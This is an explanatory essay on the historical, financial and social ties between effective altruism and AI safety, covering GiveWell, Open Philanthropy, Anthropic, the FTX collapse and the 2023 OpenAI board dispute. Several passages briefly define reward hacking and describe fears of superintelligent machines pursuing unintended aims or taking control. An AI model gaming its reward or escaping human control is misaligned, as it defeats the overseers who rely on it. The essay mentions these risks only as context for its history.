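# Why AI safety is associated with effective altruism in the West, and whether the association holds in other countries

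## What effective altruism and AI safety are, and four ways they are tied

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, begun in the late 2000s, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money and time do the most good. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. EA grew out of charity for the very poor, while AI safety grew out of speculation about machines more intelligent than people. Many people in the United States and Britain nevertheless treat them as one thing, because effective altruists supplied much of AI safety's early money, staff and arguments. People there who dislike EA may therefore dismiss a sound argument about dangerous AI because they associate it with the movement. Whether the same happens in countries such as China and India depends on how much of the Western connection exists there.

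### Effective altruism

In November 1971 some nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries were doing wrong by not sending them money. He assumed that suffering and death from such causes are bad, and that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He thought his conclusion also followed from a weaker principle, that we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He gave the example of someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. That person should wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with the child's death.

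Singer then argued that the duty to help does not depend on the child being close by or on the walker being the only person there. A Bengali ten thousand miles away has the same claim on us once relief organisations can deliver the aid, and a crowd of idle onlookers would not lessen the walker's duty. He concluded that giving to famine relief is an obligation, and that someone who spends the money on fashionable clothes instead acts wrongly. Singer answered the complaint that this asks far too much of people by saying that ordinary standards of behaviour were at fault.

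According to GiveWell's own history, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs in finance in 2007, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and set up GiveWell to find out how much good charities do per dollar. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill helped to launch Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Giving What We Can's *We're a global community giving part of our income* lists 11,207 pledgers. *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism* (Dragicevic, 2022) dates the term "effective altruism" to 2011.

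The movement is distinctive more for asking people to compare causes than for asking them to give. MacAskill's *Effective Altruism* cites an estimate that malaria nets save a life for about $3,500, and compares this with the roughly $9.5 million that the US government typically spends to save one. He argues that personal attachment is a poor guide to choosing a cause when the gaps are this large, and proposes judging each problem by its scale, neglect and tractability. Effective altruists who apply this test have mostly settled on three causes. Global health and poverty does well on tractability, and catastrophic risk does best on scale. Farmed animals do well on neglect, since people kill some 60 billion of them a year for food and American donors give only tens of millions of dollars to help them.

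AI became part of EA through the third cause, existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. MacAskill's examples of such risks are nuclear war, extreme climate change and a man-made pandemic. The definition of EA does not require work on AI. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, lists AI work as one of five examples, alongside malaria nets and factory farming, and adds that the movement's focus could easily change.

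In practice, AI now has a very large place in effective altruism. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss) reports answers from about 1,850 people. AI risk and global health tied for first place, with around 70 percent of respondents rating each a top or near-top priority. In the first such survey, in 2015, global health had led clearly. The more involved people were, the more they favoured AI, while the less involved leaned towards poverty and climate change. An outsider who meets the movement through its most committed members will therefore see more support for AI work than there is across the whole membership.

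### AI safety and the ideas around it

People use "AI safety" in a wide sense and a narrow one. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the wide sense, which covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The paper also shows that researchers often talk as if the field dealt only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. EA is associated with this narrower field. The association is much weaker, even in California, if AI safety includes every effort to reduce harm from AI.

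In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace the narrower field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if people built a machine that surpassed them and did not share their aims. Later researchers turned this worry into engineering problems such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work its supervisors cannot fully check. Research on AI ethics grew partly out of critical theory and the social study of science, and it concentrates on harms AI already causes. In Roytburg and Miller's network of conference authors from 2020 to 2025, 83 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics.

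Longtermism is the moral view that most often connects EA to AI. In the post *‘Longtermism’*, MacAskill defines it as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time; "strong" longtermism makes it *the* key priority. The argument for it rests on how many people could live in the future. If a hundred people will one day live for every person alive now, provided humanity survives, then cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, about as many lives as there are people in the world today. Effective altruists disagree about whether to reason this way. When Pedersen and Moss asked whether effects on the very long-term future matter most in doing good, the answers clustered around two separate points on the scale.

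The rationalist community is closely related to EA and often mistaken for it. It formed online and in the San Francisco Bay Area around Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, and its members care about reasoning well under uncertainty. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. An October 2026 explainer by the news agency AFP, carried in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes a heavy overlap between the two movements in members and ideas. But a person can accept Yudkowsky's warning without believing in a duty to give to strangers.

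### The four ties

EA and AI safety share arguments, people, money and a reputation.

The shared argument extends the pond example. If distance in space does not weaken a person's claim on us, perhaps distance in time does not either. Future people could vastly outnumber the living, so preventing extinction scores very high on scale. AI safety also scores high on neglect: *Effective altruism in depth* compares a few thousand researchers working on alignment (making AI systems pursue human values) with the hundreds of thousands, possibly millions, of people working to make AI more powerful. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes ideas from EA, longtermism and the study of existential risk as foundational to the field.

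Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, is an example of the tie through shared people. According to the AFP piece, he was once the roommate of Dario Amodei, who co-founded and runs the AI company Anthropic, and is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, another co-founder. The piece also reports that Dario Amodei says he is not part of effective altruism. This tie can therefore be loose, and may consist of conviction, employment, or only friendship and family.

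The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was for a long time the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety. It was incubated by GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Open Philanthropy's *About Us*, Tuna and Moskovitz were its main funders.

Reputation differs from the other ties because outsiders create it. The fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency magnate and vocal supporter of EA, damaged the movement's name for reasons unrelated to how AI systems behave. In October 2026 The Economist reported that the US secretary of war calls the philosophy "defective altruism", in a leader that also ran in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. The Economist is wary of the movement, but observes that American critics of AI doomerism (the belief that AI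 may destroy humanity) find it easier to attack the people than the argument.

Any of the four ties can exist without the others. A computer scientist can take an EA-linked grant to study the inner workings of language models and still reject longtermism. A civil servant may find Bostrom's writing convincing without ever meeting an effective altruist. Former members of a student EA group may do safety work at a company on an ordinary salary, long after they have stopped believing in EA. A minister who has read one hostile article can treat a safety researcher as a doomer, regardless of who funds the researcher or what she thinks about future generations.

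In the United States and Britain, though, the four ties formed at roughly the same time and strengthened one another. Ahmed and colleagues describe a community whose recruiting and research reinforce each other. In their account, a computer science student joins a reading group, browses the forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and ends up building language models at a technology company. Because the ties developed together, it is hard to tell whether AI safety owes its standing in the West to its arguments, its funders or its social networks. Countries where only some of the ties exist offer a way to separate these explanations.

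### Fearing AI without effective altruism, and the reverse

Worrying about advanced AI requires a factual belief, that such systems may do great harm, and a reason to care about that harm. Impartial concern for all people, present and future, is one such reason, but there are simpler ones. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, prefers to tell non-philosophers that "you and everyone you know might die", which doesn't require them to accept any controversial philosophy. The commentator Matthew Yglesias takes much the same view in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*.

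Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments don't need longtermism to justify preventing AI disasters, nuclear wars and pandemics, because an ordinary cost-benefit analysis that counts only their own citizens is enough. For a rough example, the United States has about 340 million people, and MacAskill values a life at $9.5 million. A measure that cut the chance of a disaster killing all of them by one in a thousand would save 340,000 lives on average, worth about $3.2 trillion, without counting foreigners or future generations. This calculation doesn't show how likely an AI disaster is, or whether any policy would reduce the chance by that much, but it does show that a finance ministry with no interest in the far future could still have reason to pay. Shulman and Thornley think democracies are better off without the longtermist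 argument, which would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive.

People can also care about AI safety out of professional pride, without holding any theory of charity. Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss researchers who regard AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of finding hazards in a designed system, estimating how likely they are and reducing them. Some organisations are concerned about AI risk and also openly criticise EA. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks from AI seriously, rejects a sole focus on human-level AI, and finds gaps in both longtermism and effective altruism when people apply them to AI's social and political effects.

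A person can also be an effective altruist without supporting AI safety. GiveWell has directed more than $2.6 billion to programmes that save or improve lives, and a donor who gives only to its malaria charities is as much an effective altruist as anyone at an AI company. People who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge gave 48 percent of their 2025 donations to global health and wellbeing, and 14 percent to all catastrophic risks together. Some respondents to the EA survey would give nothing to longtermist causes.

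A reader of the survey objected that many people now expect dangerous AI within ten years, so they don't need longtermism to worry about it. The survey team answered that respondents who rated AI risk highly also gave much more to longtermist causes and tended to agree that the far future matters most. The finding about giving is weak evidence, because the survey's longtermist category included global catastrophic risks, and someone afraid that AI would kill them within ten years would naturally have picked it. The finding about the far future is stronger evidence, and it shows that concern about AI and longtermism do go together within the movement. But everyone in the sample had some contact with EA, so the survey can't explain why people without that contact, such as a physicist in Shanghai or a regulator in Nairobi, worry about AI.

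### The test for each country

The questions for each country, then, are which of the four ties are present and whether EA's reputation changes how people receive AI safety work.

Each tie requires different evidence. Shared arguments appear in the reasons that scientists and officials give, which may be longtermist or may concern national security, social order or ordinary engineering. Careers, student groups and fellowships show shared people, and grant records show shared money. A shared reputation is harder to establish. A hostile newspaper article shows only that EA's bad reputation has reached a country. For that reputation to matter, the people who fund, hire or listen to AI safety researchers must have heard of EA, connect the researchers with it, and treat them differently as a result. Researchers trained by EA and living on EA-linked grants might therefore face no suspicion in a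 country where nobody in power knows the term. People in a country with no effective altruists could still become suspicious of AI safety researchers by reading translated news from Washington.

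## How effective altruists came to fund and staff AI safety

### Before effective altruism had a name

The first organisations to work on AI risk are older than effective altruism. In 2000 Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its staff wanted the first machine far more intelligent than people to be "Friendly", Yudkowsky's term for having goals that people could live with. In 2003 Bostrom published the essay *Astronomical Waste*, which concludes that utilitarians, who believe we should produce as much wellbeing as possible, should put reducing existential risk above everything else. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

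Karnofsky met people from this circle, including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He described the meetings in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The people he met were part of the community around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose writers mostly discussed how to reason well. They pointed him to Bostrom's essay and told him that AI was an especially important existential risk. Karnofsky calls them "pre-effective-altruists" because nobody used the term yet and he didn't see altruism as their main interest. As he remembers it, LessWrong's writers rarely discussed charity before 2010, when the site ran a contest for the best article on the subject. Giving What We Can and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours became full-time operations in 2012.

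The people who worried about AI and the people who compared charities got to know each other over several years, and effective altruism formed out of both groups. Concern about AI was therefore part of the movement from the start.

### GiveWell's doubts

Karnofsky enjoyed these people's company and writing, but he didn't think donors should fund them. In 2010 he wrote on the GiveWell blog that Yudkowsky's institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good, and in 2012 he gave his reasons in a long post on LessWrong.

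Karnofsky thought a machine built to the institute's plan would be extremely dangerous even if its designers did everything they intended. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even in a scenario where a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked the proof that the machine was Friendly. His reasons were that a single mistake about human values, or in the machine's model of the world, could be fatal, and that nobody would have tested the theory beforehand.

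He also thought the institute's staff had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool works out the best option and displays it, as Google Maps does with routes, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to come in the form of tools, which could even help people solve the safety problem, and he complained that the staff had assumed it would be an agent without arguing for that assumption.

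His remaining complaints were about the organisation. Few people with relevant expertise had endorsed its work, and he thought its staff overrated their own rationality. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Supporters of the institute often told Karnofsky that its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success made it worth funding. He rejected this as a version of Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle about a stranger who asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward. If the reward is big enough, anyone who decides by multiplying it by its probability will hand over the wallet, however little they believe the stranger. Yudkowsky and Vassar rejected the argument too. Karnofsky still considered existential risk a promising cause, and suggested that donors who cared about it save their money for later.

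The man who would later direct effective altruism's largest AI grants had known since 2007 of a calculation about future generations that could justify work on AI, but he rejected it for years. The calculation alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why effective altruists turned to AI.

### Open Philanthropy's turn to AI

Karnofsky changed his mind mainly because he changed his view of the experts. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and if they ignored MIRI they probably had good objections. He moved to San Francisco in 2013, got to know people who worked in machine learning, and gathered that most of their colleagues had no particular objection but either weren't interested or feared looking unserious.

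Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before it came out in 2014. He found its message very similar to MIRI's, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, agreed that aligning machines' values with ours was a problem. None of the AI researchers whose criticisms Karnofsky read used his distinction between tools and agents. As he learned about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions, he also came to think that it might make agents easier to build than tools. In January 2015, a conference on AI held by the Future of Life Institute, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, removed his remaining doubts.

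Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Fortune (2015) reported that 37 research groups had received $7 million in grants by July 2015. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* puts Open Philanthropy's contribution at $1,186,000, about a sixth of that sum. So most of the money in this early round came from Musk, who was not part of effective altruism.

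For a time Karnofsky worried that Musk's gift and the success of Bostrom's book had made the field too popular to need him. By 2016 he had changed his mind, partly because he had revised his view of how soon very powerful AI might arrive. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he made the subject a major priority for that year. The same year, Open Philanthropy made its largest AI grant until then, giving $5.5 million to a new centre under Russell at Berkeley, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to effective altruists, Open Philanthropy's programme officer Dewey (2017) said the work was taking up a lot of its senior staff's time. That October, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy gave the institute $3.75 million, five years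 after Karnofsky had refused to recommend it.

Friendship played some part in this. Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from the Future of Humanity Institute and investigated the MIRI grant. Karnofsky calls his changing social circle a relatively minor factor. Outsiders can't check that, but Karnofsky had resisted that circle's arguments for about seven years and accepted them only after people outside it had done so.

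### The argument in numbers

Karnofsky judged AI by the three tests that effective altruists apply to any cause. He rated it extremely high on scale, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability.

Singer reports in a 2026 newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, which expects the money to save more than 340,000 lives. That comes to roughly $7,600 a life, which is approximate because some of the money went to programmes that improve lives without saving them.

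Now suppose that $10 million spent on AI safety would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. About 8 billion people are alive, so the money would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. On these assumptions, AI safety would save six times as many lives per dollar as the charities, without counting anyone not yet born.

The effect could be a good deal smaller and AI safety would still save more lives per dollar in expectation. At $7,600 a life, $10 million given to the charities saves about 1,300 people. A safety grant of the same size matches that if it cuts the chance of extinction by 1,300 in 8 billion, or about one in six million. To match malaria nets at the $3,500 a life that MacAskill cites, the grant would have to cut the chance by about one in 2.8 million. For a longtermist who expects a hundred future people for every person now alive, a cut of one in 600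 million would be enough to match the charities at $7,600 a life.

The argument for funding AI safety depends mostly on scale. Neglectedness matters because it affects how much a grant can achieve. $10 million could double the number of researchers in a field that has only a dozen, but it might make no noticeable difference in a crowded one. Tractability depends on how much the money changes the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure. Researchers can test bed nets by handing them out in some villages and not in others, then comparing the number of deaths. They can't run a trial like that for extinction, and if a safety grant did avert a disaster, nobody would know.

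The probability combines two guesses: the chance that AI will cause extinction at all, and the fraction of that chance that the grant removes. If the chance is one in a hundred, the grant breaks even by removing one part in 60,000 of it. People have little feeling for numbers this small, so a reduction that sounds easy may not be. Someone who guesses that $10 million cuts the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million, rather than one in a million, gets a cost of $125,000 a life and should give to the charities instead. No experiment could show which guess is right. The money might also do harm. In 2012 Karnofsky thought that the institute's work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase it.

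By 2016 he had found that the researchers he took most seriously didn't rely on minute probabilities, but gave reasons to think the scenarios they feared had at least a 1 percent chance of happening, or at least 10 percent. This answers the charge that the danger itself is a Pascal's Mugging. But a donor still has to judge how much a particular grant reduces the danger, with little to go on besides the quality of the people and their plan. Singer, whose argument about the drowning child inspired the movement, has often complained that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction from AI, although he now thinks that controlling AI is no longer a long-term question.

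### From grants to jobs

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit little more than a year old. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy's staff expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. The staff reasoned that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, an organisation at the front of the research would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. They considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two best candidates to be that organisation. They had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, since some breakthroughs might need to stay secret, and hoped to influence its approach.

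Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky was already engaged to Daniela Amodei, and that he shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were both technical advisers to the foundation and researchers at OpenAI, which was to receive the $30 million. Dario Amodei and Christiano had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Roytburg and Miller credit with turning the philosophers' worries into a technical research agenda. These connections show how small the field was, though they don't prove that the foundation judged badly.

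The careers organisation 80,000 Hours directed people into AI safety, as Open Philanthropy directed money. Effective altruists had often encouraged graduates to take the best-paid job they could find and donate part of their pay, but for AI, 80,000 Hours recommended doing the work oneself. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, described its reasoning in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. She said 80,000 Hours considered AI safety important, tractable and neglected, on the grounds that everybody was working on AI ethics and nobody on existential risk. Ahmed objects that the field now has too much money to be called neglected. The 80,000 Hours job board sent readers to OpenAI and Anthropic, and later to Microsoft and the British government.

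AI Watch, an online database of people and organisations in AI safety, gives a rough idea of the field's growth. It lists 359 positions that began in 2015, 627 in 2016 and 931 in 2021. One person can hold several positions, and Christiano is listed under ten organisations, including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. The jump in 2016 coincides with Open Philanthropy's turn to AI, but also with OpenAI's first full year and the research that Musk had paid for, so these counts don't show how much of the growth was due to effective altruists.

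### Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with five other former OpenAI employees, Vox reported in 2023. The founders said they wanted a company that put safety first from the start. One of them, the physicist Jared Kaplan, argued that safety researchers need to experiment on the most advanced models, which virtually only well-funded companies can build.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first round of investment, which raised $124 million in 2021 and included Moskovitz. Tallinn had discussed tools and agents with Karnofsky in a published exchange ten years earlier. In 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's lead grantmaker on AI governance, held the board seat belonging to the investors from that round. He had been executive director of the Singularity Institute in 2012 and had read a draft of Karnofsky's criticisms of it.

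In 2023 Anthropic also planned a trust that would eventually elect three of the company's five directors. The trust's first five trustees included Christiano, as well as the interim head of a foundation that supports effective altruist causes and a former managing director of GiveWell. Vox's reporter thought the trustees came disproportionately from one social movement.

Anthropic's ties to effective altruism don't make its founders effective altruists. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that Time magazine found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders, but that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. Anyone can look up the investors and trustees, but the founders' convictions are known only from what they say. The early investors mattered less once bigger ones arrived. By the summer of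 2023, Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion, about $400 million of it from Google. The staff connection continued when Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Holden Karnofsky*.

### The funders' share and the members

The share of AI safety money that comes from EA-linked funders depends on the year and on what is counted. EA-linked funders supplied about a sixth of the 2015 round. Two years later, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was more than four times as large as that whole round. Its staff wrote then that they often hesitated to supply too high a proportion of an organisation's funding. They were comfortable funding OpenAI because it had other large sources of money, but admitted that this was less true of the other AI groups they supported. Several of the small specialist organisations must therefore have depended heavily on one foundation.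 Open Philanthropy later counted more than 240 grants in its AI programme.

Nobody can give a reliable percentage for EA-linked funders' share of AI safety funding today, because AI companies don't publish what they spend on their own safety researchers, and several governments now run AI safety institutes. EA-linked funders probably still provide much of the charitable money that goes to researchers outside the companies, but their share must be a good deal smaller when company payrolls are included. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed makes a different comparison, saying that the view that general AI will solve all social problems attracts far more funding than work on the harms AI already causes, but she gives no figures.

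The movement's members are more alike than the general public. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that 68.8 percent of respondents to the 2024 EA survey are male, 75 percent are white and 70 percent lean left, with an average age of 32.4. Singer reports from the same survey that 61 percent would put the movement's resources into relieving the present suffering of people and animals, while 35 percent favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Around 70 percent rated AI a top or near-top priority, so many members evidently care about AI but would still spend more on other things. A handful of donors and grantmakers, rather than the members, decided how much money went to AI.

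### How newcomers joined

Grants and job boards don't fully explain why a student would choose a career in AI risk. Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied this for *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They use "epistemic culture" to mean the values and methods with which a community produces knowledge. They began in 2022 with the Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave money to longtermist projects. They then analysed the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed also interviewed people in the field. In a talk at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, she introduced a second study by the same group, on the daily work of people in AI alignment.

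People post research on the forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it. This spreads ideas fast, but a paper's first readers tend to share its assumptions. Forecasts add urgency, since a student who believes general AI may be three to five years away has a reason to change plans now. Research papers give computer scientists specific problems to work on, and prizes attract outsiders by paying for work on questions the organisers choose. Members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to influence how others think about AI. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reads the study as an ethnography of a closely connected community and sees in it a risk of monoculture.

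In the Overthink interview, Ahmed said that most of the recruits had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some philosophy or physics. They had read *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* or MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Most of the people she interviewed struck her as very earnest, and many seemed to be looking for a community that would take their worries seriously. Not all of them believed in longtermism. Ahmed first heard of effective altruism in 2019, from Bay Area acquaintances she met during fieldwork in China. Even then, people wearing the movement's merchandise told her that they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community.

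The research explains well how someone drawn to effective altruism can end up in AI safety, but it is weaker evidence of how many researchers came that way. Ahmed and her colleagues began with a fund that supported longtermist projects. They also define the community by its interest in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk, so they would be expected to find those ideas at its foundations. This approach could easily miss a robotics engineer who took up AI safety without visiting the forums.

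Other evidence also suggests that the field developed somewhat apart from universities. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes a young research community that held workshops at large AI conferences but had no conference of its own. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* likewise describes researchers who built their own intellectual community outside academia, although the subject has since become more common in computer science departments. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its central claim. This suggests that researchers seldom check one another's results, though Navaie coded the papers alone and the sample was very small.

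### The older roots of the concern

The fear of losing control to machines is older than effective altruism. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who wrote that the catastrophe of machine dominance comes nearer as machines become more capable. In 1965, seven years before Singer's essay on famine, the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design still better machines. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

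*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety partly to safety engineering and dates its development into a distinct field to the mid-2010s. By then Russell, an AI researcher, had taken up the problem, and Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had voiced fears about AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, began warning publicly of catastrophe in 2023, after seeing what large language models could do. Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks.

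One could argue from this evidence that the danger is plausible enough for scientists to notice on their own, and that effective altruists only drew attention to it. Karnofsky's history partly supports that view. He disagreed with the people who became effective altruists and changed his mind when Russell and others agreed with them, so a mainstream scientist helped persuade the movement's main funder.

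For decades after Turing, Wiener and Good described the problem, almost nobody worked on it. The people who eventually worked on it full-time came from Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's organisations. When Karnofsky looked for experts, he found nobody who had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. He concluded that people in the effective altruism community were significantly, though not exclusively, responsible for the attention it had received.

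The scientists who joined later also had some ties to that community. Open Philanthropy funded Russell's centre. It had also funded the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio signed in May 2023. These scientists didn't necessarily get their opinions from their funders, and Russell had agreed with Bostrom two years before his centre received the grant.

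The history suggests that effective altruists amplified an older concern, which they took over from a few writers and scientists, by paying people to work on it full time. A scientist in another country can reach the same concern by reading Wiener or Russell, or by using AI models, and still find no foundation, careers service or student group to help turn it into a job.

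## The FTX collapse and the OpenAI board dispute, 2022–2023

Until late 2022, few people outside effective altruism and AI safety took much notice of the ties between them. Over the next year, newspapers reported on those ties because of the fraud at FTX and the OpenAI board dispute.

### Bankman-Fried's money

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and publicly promoted effective altruism. His career fitted the movement's old advice to earn as much as possible and give it away. In February 2022 FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund to support ambitious projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly as much as $1 billion, in its first year. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute.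 By September it had awarded $160 million.

Only part of this was for AI. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that $30 million was earmarked for AI safety, a little under a fifth of what the fund had awarded by September. The fund also gave $10 million to HelixNano, a biotechnology startup, and more than $13 million to projects linked to universities.

FTX invested much more in AI than it gave to AI safety. FTX and its executives put $500 million into Anthropic, about a third of everything Anthropic had raised by the summer of 2023. That investment made up most of the $530 million or more that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. The total is easy to mistake for charity because Anthropic presented itself as a company that put safety first.

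FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and a jury convicted him a year later. The Future Fund's staff resigned on the day of the filing and warned grantees that the fund would probably not pay the grants it had promised.

Researchers who were still waiting for their grants therefore had to find other money or other work. Those who already had the money might have to return it, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can reclaim some payments it made before it failed and use them to repay creditors. People at several AI groups told the New York Times anonymously that they feared this. According to Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade*, the administrators looked into $6.5 million that FTX had paid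 to the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction.

Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers or find new work, and recorded its support for organisations left without funding separately. FTX's failure probably made AI safety charities more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Anthropic was safer because FTX had bought shares in the company. The shares passed to the bankruptcy administrators, who sold them in 2024 for more than twice what FTX had paid.

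### What the fraud shows

The fraud reflects badly on the people who trusted Bankman-Fried. Effective altruists accepted his money, treated him as a leading figure, and made plans around a fund that never disclosed its endowment. The movement asks donors to examine charities closely, so its leaders could reasonably have examined their own donor as closely. How much blame they deserve depends on what they knew, and professional investors with better access to FTX's accounts also missed the fraud.

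Effective altruist grantmakers in AI safety rely heavily on their judgement of people and plans. They misjudged one of their most important donors, which gives outsiders some reason to doubt their judgement of researchers too.

Whether the fraud counts against effective altruism depends on whether Bankman-Fried meant what he said. In the Fortune newsletter *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, Roberts (2023) dismisses his high-minded talk as cover for robbing people. If that's right, he could have used almost any respectable cause instead. If he was sincere, the case against the philosophy is stronger, because a person who multiplies benefits by probabilities can persuade himself to gamble with other people's savings if the possible benefit is large enough.

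Whether a very capable AI model would pursue aims its designers didn't intend depends on how they build and train it, not on what happened at FTX and Alameda. Russell had taken the danger seriously years before FTX existed, and Hinton and Bengio began to warn of catastrophe months after it failed. The fraud is perhaps a reason to worry a little less about AI for someone who worried only because effective altruists told him to, but not for someone who had followed the arguments. Critics still connected the fraud with AI safety within weeks, among them the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in an article of 30 November 2022.

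### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. By 2023 it also had a for-profit arm, in which Microsoft had invested $13 billion, but the nonprofit's board still controlled that arm and had a duty to ensure that OpenAI's AI benefited humanity. The directors could therefore dismiss a chief executive, even one who was making investors a lot of money.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave no examples. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at a think tank; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned in protest.

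More than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too, and later testified that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Within days Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

Toner and McCauley both had close ties to effective altruism, as Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) reported four days after the firing. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's central institutions, and MacAskill had named her that year among a small group of senior figures. Both also sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI,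 which also had links to the movement.

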